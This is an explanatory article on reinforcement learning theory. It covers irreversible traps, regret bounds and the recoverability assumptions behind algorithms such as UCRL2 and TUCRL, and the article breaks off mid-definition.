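# Traps and irreversible catastrophes in reinforcement learning safety

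## What is a trap, and why can a learner not simply learn to avoid it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. A trap is a situation that the program can enter but not leave, and in which it can never again do as well as before. For example, a robot at the bottom of a stairwell it cannot climb is in a trap.

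Traps matter for AI safety because trial and error works only if the learner survives its errors. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call errors that nobody can repair *catastrophes*. Their examples include medical errors, car crashes, accidents with autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. They point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

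### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the basic terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the current *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and joints. A robot that burns out its motor has therefore changed the state of the environment.

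The standard mathematical model of all this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which is a tuple

$$M = (S, A, s_0, P, R).$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $s_0$ the agent's starting state. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ gives the rewards, which may depend on the state, the action or both. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting that gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

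The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, not a high reward on the next step. For tasks with no natural end that total can be infinite, so the usual practice is to shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, giving

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards get.

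A small change to one of the textbook's own examples turns a setback into a trap. A robot that collects empty cans in an office can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge when its battery is low. If it searches on a low battery, it sometimes runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It then receives a reward of −3 and carries on with a full battery. If nobody can rescue it, the robot stays where it is and never collects another can. Assuming it would otherwise have averaged one can per step, the same mistake now reduces its discounted return by about 100 cans at $\gamma = 0.99$, rather than by a few.

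An agent usually starts without knowing $P$ or $R$, so it has to use some of its actions as experiments. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn what it does, not because it looks best now. The crudest version is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

Researchers measure how much an agent loses by having to learn as *regret*: the expected reward of a reference policy, usually the best one, minus the expected reward of the agent, with both starting from the same place. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent doesn't know the best policy at the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$ (like $\sqrt{T}$, say), the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as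 the formal meaning of an agent having learned its environment. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per step stays the same however much experience the agent gathers.

### Absorbing states, with and without a reset

An *absorbing state* is one that the agent can never leave. The flat battery without a rescuer is an absorbing state. Absorbing states are also common in ordinary reinforcement learning, where they are harmless.

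Many tasks divide into *episodes*, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and a *reset* then puts the agent back at the start. The next episode does not depend on how the last one ended. The textbook treats the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever, so that one formula for total reward covers both tasks that end and tasks that do not. An episode with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 becomes the infinite sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which has the same sum.

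Mathematically, this absorbing state looks just like the stranded robot's, but here the agent gets a reset. In the classic pole-balancing task, where an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on it, someone or something sets the pole vertical again after each failure, so the agent can drop it as often as it needs to. A real trap has no reset. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions absorbing states of this kind, which represent safety constraints from which there is no recovery.

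Some authors use the word "trap" for the resettable kind too. *TW-CRL* (2025), which presents a method for learning reward functions, defines trap states within episodic tasks as a set of non-goal states from which every action leads back into the set with probability 1. An agent that enters the set stays there until the episode ends. The method then constructs a reward function that penalises those states, so that the agent avoids them in later episodes. In that setting a learner can learn to avoid traps by falling into them, because it gets further episodes in which to apply what it learned.

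### Three definitions of a trap

Definitions of a trap differ even in settings without resets. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define it by reachability alone, as a subset of states from which the agent cannot get to the remaining states. Kosoy defines it by loss, as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on software demonstrations of idealised learning agents, requires both in a strong form, with no transitions out and very low reward.

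A one-way door shows how the first two definitions differ. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and a door that locks behind it leads to a second room with the same reward. The second room is a trap under the reachability definition because the agent can't return to the first, but not under Kosoy's, because the agent loses no reward by going through the door. Varying the reward in the second room also illustrates the third definition.

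| Pay per step in the second room | Cohen and colleagues | Kosoy | Aslanides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trap | no trap | no trap |
| 0.9 | trap | trap | no trap |
| 0 | trap | trap | trap |

In the middle row, the agent's regret is linear even though the room gives a high reward of 0.9 per step, because the agent falls another 0.1 behind on every step and can never catch up.

Kosoy also has a more exact version, which attaches to actions. Scale the discounted total by $(1-\gamma)$, so that a reward of 1 on every step counts as 1. Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the best scaled total that the agent can still expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 1. In that limit any finite run of bad steps weighs nothing, and only permanent losses remain visible. The actions that avoid traps are those with the highest $Q^0$:

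$$A^0(s) = \arg\max_a Q^0(s,a).$$

Going through the door into the equally good room has $Q^0 = 1$, the same as staying put, so both actions belong to $A^0$. If the room offered 0.9 instead, going through the door would not belong to $A^0$.

This version handles chance sensibly. An action with a 1% risk of permanent ruin, and a reward of 1 per step otherwise, has $Q^0 = 0.99$. It counts as entering a trap if there is a safe alternative with $Q^0 = 1$. If every available action carries the same risk, none counts as entering a trap, because no alternative has a higher $Q^0$.

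The most useful definition of a trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave, and from which the best attainable long-run reward is lower than it was before entry. The first condition preserves the everyday meaning of the word. The second matters for safety, because a one-way door into an equally good room should not count as a danger. The agent may still be able to move within a trap, like a robot that is stuck at the bottom of a stairwell but can drive around the basement.

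### Two mirror-image environments

Kosoy's argument that no algorithm can be sure of avoiding traps uses only two environments and two actions. In the first environment, the agent starts in state $s_1$. Each time it takes action $a$, it stays there and receives a reward of 1. If it takes action $b$, it moves to state $s_2$ and receives 0 for ever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same, but with the actions swapped, so $b$ earns the reward and $a$ leads to $s_2$. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in.

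Consider an agent that acts for $T$ steps. Before its first action it has seen only $s_1$, which looks the same in both environments, so its first choice cannot depend on which one it is in. Let $p$ be the probability that it opens with $b$. In the first environment, it earns nothing with probability $p$, while the best policy collects $T$, so its expected regret is at least $pT$. By the same reasoning, its expected regret in the second environment is at least $(1-p)T$. These two bounds add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more.

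An agent that always opens with $a$ does perfectly in the first environment and loses all $T$ in the second. An agent that picks its first action by a fair coin toss has an expected loss of $T/2$ in each. No probability $p$ of opening with $a$ makes both losses small, and because the losses are proportional to $T$, the average loss per step does not shrink in a longer run. In Kosoy's terms, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

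The agent's ignorance alone would cause little regret. Suppose we remove $s_2$, so that the wrong action gives a reward of 0 for one step and leaves the agent where it was. The agent can then try $a$, see what reward it gets, and switch if necessary, for a total regret of at most 1. (An environment with a single state like this is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine, and researchers have long had algorithms with sublinear regret for bandits.) The agent knows equally little at the start of both versions and learns just as much from its first action. With the trap, though, an agent that chose wrongly learns which action was right only when it can no longer take it. A harsher penalty in $s_2$ would not help, because there is no later decision for it to influence.

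Many practical algorithms do worse than the argument shows they must. Suppose the agent starts with the right action, learns that it is right, and then keeps exploring $\varepsilon$-greedily with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With two actions available, it takes the fatal one with probability 0.05 on each step. The chance that it is still in $s_1$ after 100 steps is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

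If the designers can tell the agent in advance that the first environment has a probability of 99%, the agent should open with $a$, and its regret averaged over the two environments is $0.01T$. This is far better than $T/2$, but it is still linear in $T$, and it stays linear unless the designers know for certain which environment the agent is in.

Marcus Hutter described almost the same pair of environments in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first output sends it either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. Hutter likewise concluded that no single system can do well in both environments, but he suggested counting the wrong first choice as one error rather than as the loss of all later reward, because it is unfair to blame somebody too much for a single decision made with too little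 information.

This has some merit as a way to rank learning algorithms, because an agent that guessed wrong in the mirror-image environments was no less competent than one that guessed right. But it seems to me irrelevant as a measure of safety, since a car crash harms the passengers whether or not the algorithm had a fair chance.

### When caution is also a mistake

An agent that avoids traps by refusing to try anything unfamiliar may also miss a high reward that would last for ever. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this dilemma with what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their diagram, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing marks which is which. Any action the agent has not yet tried could lead to either outcome, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

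The two dangers trade off against each other. Suppose the agent has one familiar action that gives a reward of ½ per step, and one unknown action that leads permanently either to heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, or to hell, where it is 0. An agent that sticks with the familiar action for all $T$ steps collects $T/2$, but misses out on another $T/2$ if the unknown action would have led to heaven. An agent that tries the unknown action at once has no regret if it finds heaven, but has a regret of $T/2$ if it finds hell.

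Waiting does not help either. If the agent takes the familiar action for $k$ steps and then tries the unknown one, its regret is $k/2$ in the heaven case and $(T-k)/2$ in the hell case. The familiar action reveals nothing about the unknown one, so the agent cannot choose $k$ differently in the two cases, and the two regrets always sum to $T/2$. At least one of them is therefore $T/4$ or more for any strategy, including a randomised one.

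Cohen and colleagues give a human version of the Heaven or Hell problem. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous every day. Most people would say he chose well. He could do so because he already knew a lot about falling, whereas the agent knows nothing comparable about its untried action.

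Something therefore has to be added to the problem before any learner can solve it. Designers can assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent knowledge of the dangers in advance, or let it ask someone who has that knowledge. Kosoy argues that requiring prior knowledge is less demanding than it sounds, at least for tasks that people can already do, because people have the knowledge and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Designers can write it down as a formal specification or keep a human involved while the agent learns. Kosoy prefers the second option because much of what people know is partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

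Training in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, is another way to supply the missing information, and it works to the extent that the simulator matches the world. Kosoy lists controlling a spaceship, surgery and rescue work as tasks where the match may not be close enough. Plaut and colleagues similarly worry that a sufficiently general agent trained in a controlled laboratory will sooner or later meet a situation that the laboratory did not include, and will again face an untried action, this time without a reset.

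## How do the standard guarantees leave traps out?

Proofs that a learning algorithm will do well almost always rely on an assumption that makes traps impossible or harmless. Plaut and colleagues classify these assumptions and show that most authors assume every error is recoverable, either because the agent can always find its way back, someone resets it periodically, or the chosen measure of regret doesn't penalize past errors. Fewer papers rely on prior knowledge of the dangers, and fewer still on asking for help.

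### Assuming a way back

The most common assumption concerns which states the agent can reach from which others. Under a fixed policy, the agent's path through the states is a random process called a Markov chain. Some states are *transient*, meaning the agent eventually stops visiting them. The rest fall into *recurrent classes*. Once the agent enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in the class.

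Researchers classify MDPs by what these chains look like under different policies. The table illustrates each class with a three-state version of the can-collecting robot. In most rows, the states are a full, a low and a flat battery.

| Class | Condition | Example | Trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, or ergodic in the strict sense | Under every policy, the agent keeps returning to every state | The battery drains whatever the robot does, and a rescuer recharges it whenever it is flat | No |
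| Unichain | Every policy produces a single recurrent class, plus perhaps some transient states | The battery drains whatever the robot does, and nobody rescues it | No |
| Communicating | For every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other | The robot can wait without using power, recharge, or search until it is flat, and a rescuer comes | No |
| Weakly communicating | Like communicating, but with extra states that are transient under every policy | The robot starts in a box, leaves it for good on the first step, and can then switch between full and low or stay put | No |
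| Multichain | None | The robot can wait, recharge or search, and if it runs flat nobody comes | Yes |

*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) highlights the difference between "every" and "some" in these conditions. The robot in the third row could wait forever with a full battery and never see the other two states, so its environment is not recurrent. The environment is still communicating, because the robot could visit those states. Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP of either kind is weakly communicating. Connecting two unichain environments with one action in each direction generally breaks the unichain condition, though the result is still weakly communicating.

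The multichain class includes all the others. Traps occur only in multichain MDPs that are not weakly communicating. *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) notes that in a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. No state in such an MDP can therefore be permanently worse than another.

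The unichain robot's battery goes flat and stays flat under every policy, so its best long-run average is zero and the flat battery is not a trap. In the last row the battery also goes flat, but that is a trap because the robot could have avoided it.

Writers on safety often use "ergodic" in a looser sense than the one in the first row. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use it to mean that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, which is the communicating condition. They object that most physical systems do not satisfy this condition, because the system would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount.

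In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) write that regret guarantees are impossible for MDPs in general, because the agent might be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They therefore assume a weakly communicating MDP, the broadest of the standard classes in which this problem does not arise. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) makes the same assumption, even for agents that must respect safety constraints.

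### UCRL2 and the diameter

The algorithm UCRL2 shows what the assumption contributes to a guarantee. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around an MDP by its *diameter*:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

For each pair of states we take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average, and $D$ is the time for the worst pair. The diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

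$$34 \, D \, |S| \sqrt{|A| \, T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

This bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so it is sublinear. The growth rate is more interesting than the exact values, because the constants are large. For a robot with three states, three actions, a diameter of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees an average loss of at most 9% of the maximum reward after ten billion steps, and 1% after a trillion.

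Now suppose the robot's battery can run out, and a rescuer then arrives with probability 1/1000 on each step. The robot waits 1000 steps on average, so the diameter is at least 1000. The bound on average loss is proportional to $D$ and falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a diameter 100 times as large requires about 10,000 times as many steps for the same guarantee. If the rescuer never comes, $D$ and the bound are both infinite, so the theorem still holds but no longer limits regret.

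No algorithm can remove the dependence on $D$ altogether. Jaksch and his co-authors also prove that for any algorithm, and any sufficiently large $D$ and $T$ with $T \geq D|S||A|$, there is an MDP of diameter $D$ in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{D|S||A|T}$. If we choose $D$ so that $T = D|S||A|$, this bound becomes $0.015\,T$, which is linear in $T$. So for any long enough planned run, there is an environment in which the agent can get back from every state but takes so long to find the way that it still loses a fixed share of the reward.

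Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm REGAL replaces the diameter with the *span*, which is closer to how much reward a mistake loses. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest *bias* among the states. A state's bias measures how much total reward an agent gains or loses by starting there rather than elsewhere, if it acts optimally from then on. REGAL's regret grows with the span, which is never larger than the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

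Their example has two states. The first pays $1-\alpha$ per step, the second pays 1 per step forever, and one action in the first leads to the second with probability $\epsilon$. The agent can never go back, so the diameter is infinite. The span is only $\alpha/\epsilon$, because an agent that starts in the first state loses $\alpha$ per step for about $1/\epsilon$ steps. Any irreversible move makes the diameter infinite, even a harmless one, while the span measures only lost reward. If the second state paid less than the first, the loss after entering it would grow without limit and no finite span would exist, so REGAL's guarantee allows harmless irreversible moves but still leaves out traps.

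### Why optimism leads into traps

UCRL2 works by *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It divides time into episodes, which here are only planning periods and involve no reset. At the start of each one it takes four steps:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from everything it has observed so far.
2. It draws up the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with those observations.
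3. It picks the MDP in this set that offers the highest average reward, together with a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

In a communicating environment this is a good way to explore. If an unfamiliar action is as good as the agent estimated, the agent collects the reward. If not, it learns from the result and can get back to the good part of the environment in at most $D$ steps on average.

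The second half of that argument fails when there is a trap. In the earlier example, a familiar action gives a reward of ½ per step and an untried one leads to heaven or hell. The agent's observations are compatible with both, so UCRL2 plans as if the untried action leads to heaven. Early on, the familiar action may look just as promising, because a few observations with an average of ½ don't exclude a true mean close to 1. But as the agent observes more rewards from the familiar action, the highest plausible mean for that action falls towards ½, until the untried action looks better and the agent takes it.

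Optimism also distorts the agent's estimates for actions it has tried. If the robot has searched on a low battery five times without running flat, the data are compatible with zero risk, and UCRL2 favours the lowest risk the data allow. One failure would correct the estimate, but without a rescuer the robot could not use the correction. Moldovan and Abbeel make a similar point about exploration methods that favour rarely visited states. These methods rely on ergodicity, and a state that the agent can enter but not leave will have few earlier visits, so the methods favour entering it.

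### States with no way in

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents the TUCRL algorithm, which learns efficiently "in any finite Markov Decision Process" without prior knowledge. TUCRL solves a different problem from that of traps, although the quoted claim seems to cover them.

Designers often include states in an environment's description that the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a wall with a hole only in the middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves produces it from an intact wall. In the standard taxi problem, the description includes all 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them never occur. UCRL2 has no data on these states, so it assumes that they give the maximum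 reward and that some action might lead to them. It keeps choosing actions to reach them, and its regret grows linearly.

TUCRL stops making such attempts. If the agent has taken an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(|S||A|)}$ times by step $t$ without reaching a new state, the algorithm treats a transition from there to an unvisited state as impossible. In the taxi problem, which has six actions, that is about 32 tries after three million steps. The threshold rises with time, so the algorithm occasionally allows the transition again, in case it was real but rare. In the taxi experiments, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned as expected. When the experimenters removed the 100 impossible states, the two performed similarly.

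The occasional rechecking adds regret that no efficient algorithm can avoid. Fruit and his co-authors consider an environment where an action leads to a better state with probability $\varepsilon$. The best average reward is 1 if $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, and ½ if it is zero. An agent that has tried the action many times without success cannot tell a tiny $\varepsilon$ from zero, so it has to keep trying the action occasionally. Its regret when $\varepsilon$ is zero therefore cannot grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$.

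None of this protects the agent from a trap. TUCRL's guarantee assumes that the agent starts in a set of states between which it can always travel. In multichain MDPs, the agent must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. A robot whose battery can run flat with nobody to rescue it violates this requirement. A trap differs from the broken Breakout wall, which the agent can't reach, because the agent can enter a trap but can't leave. TUCRL is also optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, which can lead it to try a fatal one, as with UCRL2.

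### Resets, real and imaginary

A periodic reset takes the agent out of a trap it could not leave on its own, which limits how much reward it can lose there. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the reward is at most 1 per step, an agent that falls into a trap loses at most 100. Atari games, the taxi problem and pole balancing all have periodic resets, and Fruit and his co-authors cite them as domains that satisfy their assumption about the starting state.

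Leike (2016) explains in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can replay an Atari game after losing, so it has no strong incentive to explore carefully. In the real world, Leike argues, an agent must avoid some mistakes without ever having seen an example of them.

Some authors do not reset the agent's state between episodes, but restart the comparison with an optimal policy from wherever the agent is. Kosoy describes a version of episodic regret that compares the agent, in each episode, with a policy that made all the same choices in earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Suppose a run consists of ten episodes of 100 steps each, and the agent walks into "hell" on its first step, when it could have earned 1 per step. Its ordinary regret is 1000. Under the episodic measure, the first episode contributes 100 and the other nine contribute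 nothing, because an optimal policy that starts in hell earns nothing either. The total stays at 100 however long the run continues, so by this measure the agent has learned its environment.

Other definitions have the same effect without episodes. Plaut and colleagues include in this group every measure that compares the agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent visits, without accounting for whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. Jaksch and his co-authors give the extreme case of a zero discount factor. An agent that always takes the highest immediate reward then has no regret along its own path, even if it never reaches the states where the optimal reward is available.

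These measures can be used to rank learning algorithms, as can Hutter's proposal to count a wrong first choice as a single error. But they are misleading as evidence of safety, because the worst outcome makes it trivially easy to perform well on them.

### Leike's recoverability condition

The same weakness affects *asymptotic optimality*, the guarantee that an agent eventually acts as well as possible from its current position. An agent in hell satisfies it immediately, because no action there can improve its outcome. Leike's thesis identifies the conditions an environment must meet for this guarantee to imply low regret in the ordinary sense.

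Let $V^*_t$ be the best discounted value that an agent can still obtain from step $t$ onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It depends on what has happened so far, and therefore on the policy that the agent has followed. An environment is *recoverable* if

$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*_t] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_t] \, \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In words, take an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step $t$ and then switches to optimal behaviour. Its prospects must approach those of an agent that behaved optimally all along. With a choice between heaven and hell, one agent's prospects are 1 and the other's are 0 at every later step, so the difference never shrinks and the condition fails.

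Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average has sublinear regret, provided the discounting is well behaved. Thompson sampling, for example, is asymptotically optimal on average. It repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

Recoverability depends on how the agent discounts the future as well as on the environment. Suppose the worst mistake leaves the agent without reward for 100 steps, after which it earns 1 per step again. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of the remaining value. That share is the same at step one million as at step one, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can always return to earning 1 per step.

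The remedy is a discount function whose horizon lengthens over time. Leike suggests giving step $t$ a weight of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The same 100 lost steps are then worth about 39% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and about 5% at step one million. With a lengthening horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable.

Without recoverability, even an agent with a perfect model of its environment can have linear regret. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 earns ½ per step and can, at any time, take a single reward of 1 and earn nothing afterwards. The discounted value of staying put is $0.5/(1-0.4) \approx 0.83$, so the agent takes the 1. Once it is in this trap, its undiscounted regret grows by ½ on every step.

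### Knowing the danger in advance

A *constrained* MDP leaves the trap in the environment and adds a second signal, a cost $c_t$, with a limit $d$ on its total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

How well a constraint on expected total cost protects against a trap depends on the limit. Suppose entering the trap costs 1 and nothing else has a cost. The expected total cost is then the probability of entering the trap, so a limit of 0.01 permits a 1% chance per episode. An agent that takes this 1% chance in each of 100 independent episodes has about a 63% chance of entering the trap at least once. That may be acceptable if somebody resets the agent afterwards.

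In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe three levels of safety. The lowest limits expected total cost, the middle requires the robot to satisfy each constraint with a specified probability at each step, and the highest requires it to satisfy every constraint at every step. Among the approaches they review, those that reach the upper two levels typically start from a model of the robot or a backup controller known to be safe. Methods without such knowledge mostly just encourage safe behaviour, for example by penalising dangerous actions.

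Even a cost limit of zero doesn't help an agent that has to discover the costs by incurring them. Plaut and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving the agent knowledge beforehand. In some work the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. It can rule those actions out and explore the rest freely, and guarantees like UCRL2's apply again if it can travel between all the remaining states. In other work the agent knows one policy that is entirely safe, and someone also resets the agent periodically. With only a safe policy, a robot might know that it is safe to recharge whenever its battery is low, but not whether searching on a low battery is dangerous. To improve on the safe policy, it has to depart from it somewhere.

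Advance knowledge of this kind is realistic when engineers can write the danger down. Brunke and colleagues give a car's lane and the limits of a robot's motors as examples of constraints. Such knowledge is less realistic for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Where the assumptions hold

In a simulator or a video game, the assumption that the agent can always recover is true, because the program can restore the starting state exactly, as often as necessary, using only computing time. Guarantees for resettable environments therefore apply to the environment in which the agent learns, and a cautious agent would waste time avoiding harmless failures.

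The assumption is approximately true in a supervised laboratory. If a robot gets stuck and a technician frees it within ten minutes, the diameter is finite and depends partly on the technician's response time. The assumption covers whatever the technician can undo, such as a robot falling on its back or, if there is a spare, a burnt-out motor, but it does not cover an injured bystander.

Cohen and colleagues write that their negative results partly justify the ergodicity assumption, because the results show how bleak a learner's prospects are without it. But they also see the same results as undermining the real-world relevance of theorems that depend on the assumption, since assuming that an environment is safe does not make it safe.

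## When are traps a certainty and not just a risk?

Falling into a trap can become a certainty in two ways. By elementary probability, an agent that keeps taking the same small risk will eventually get caught, even if it knows the odds exactly. The agent may also be designed to be *asymptotically optimal* in any environment, meaning that it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. A theorem shows that such an agent has to try everything, including whatever would destroy it.

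### A one per cent risk on every trip

Dominik Baumann and colleagues open *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* with the example of a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% risk that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. A completed trip therefore earns 90 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. Even with the risk included, the direct route averages about 89 points per trip (0.99 × 90), so it looks better.

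The robot's chance of surviving $n$ trips on the direct route is $0.99^n$. After 69 trips, fewer than half of the robots that always go this way are still running. The expected total after $n$ trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90 \times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1-0.99^n),$$

which never reaches 8,910 points, however long the robot's owner waits. The safe route adds 80 points on every trip and passes 8,910 after 112 trips.

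| Trips | Chance of surviving the direct route | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8,910 | 80,000 |

The safe route takes the lead at the 23rd trip. However, a robot that sets out again immediately can make two direct trips in the time of one safe trip, so measured by time, the safe route takes the lead only after 1,900 steps. If the owner plans to retire the robot before then and cares only about points, the direct route through the crowd is the better choice.

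### Many robots or one long life

Baumann and his co-authors use the example to distinguish two averages. The *ensemble average* takes many robots with the same policy and averages their rewards on a particular trip. The *time average* follows one robot and averages its rewards over all its trips. They call a reward process *ergodic* if the two agree, which means that for every time $t$ and (with probability 1) every robot $i$,

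$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}.$$

This is a property of the rewards under one fixed policy, unlike the ergodicity of an environment.

On the safe route, both averages are 80. On the direct route, the ensemble average for the first trip is 89, but the time average is 0 for every robot, because each one is eventually destroyed and earns nothing afterwards. A company that sends a thousand robots on one trip each can expect to lose about ten of them, while one that sends a single robot on a thousand trips will almost certainly lose it.

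The paper also defines a weaker property, *asymptotic* ergodicity, which compares the averages only in the distant future. The direct route has this property, because the ensemble average on trip $t$ is $90 \times 0.99^t$, which also goes to 0. The two averages agree in the end because no robots are left, so asymptotic ergodicity is not evidence of safety.

The mistake in this example comes from looking at one trip at a time, or from discounting later trips too steeply. A robot that maximises its expected total over 100 trips chooses the safe route, so maximising expected reward is not itself the problem. Suppose the robot discounts each later trip by a factor of 0.9. The direct route is then worth $89.1/(1-0.99\times 0.9)$, or about 817 points, and the safe route $80/(1-0.9)$, or 800, so the robot goes through the crowd on every trip until someone destroys it. It prefers the safe route only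 if the discount factor is above about 0.92. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting relates to ergodicity in reinforcement learning.

Their second example shows that the expected total can mislead over any number of rounds. A player starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets all of them on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected total grows by 5% per round. But after two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three players in four are behind. A typical player's total shrinks by about 5% per round, while a few players with very large totals pull the average up. When researchers trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a version of this game where it could choose how much to bet, the resulting policies still lost points.

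### Risks that shrink over time

A repeated risk doesn't have to end in ruin if it shrinks quickly enough. If the chance of destruction on trip $k$ is $p_k$, the chance of surviving for ever is the infinite product

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

Suppose a robot makes an endless series of trips, and $p_k$ is its chance of being destroyed on trip $k$ if it survived the earlier ones. As long as every $p_k$ is below 1, the robot has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite. If $p_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, that chance is 50%. If $p_k = 1/(k+1)$, its chance of surviving $n$ trips is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually even though the risk per trip also goes to zero.

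The same arithmetic applies to learning agents, which usually explore less as they learn more. If exploration is dangerous, an agent's survival depends on how fast it cuts back, and asymptotic optimality limits how fast it can.

### What it means to act optimally in the end

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) looked for a standard that an agent could meet without initially knowing anything about its environment. They considered every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, without assuming that situations recur or that mistakes are reversible. Later work extended their definitions to random environments whose probabilities a program can calculate.

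Let $V^\pi_t$ be the discounted reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from step $t$ onwards, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the best attainable value $V^*_t$. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

$$V^*_t - V^\pi_t \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this holds for the average gap so far:

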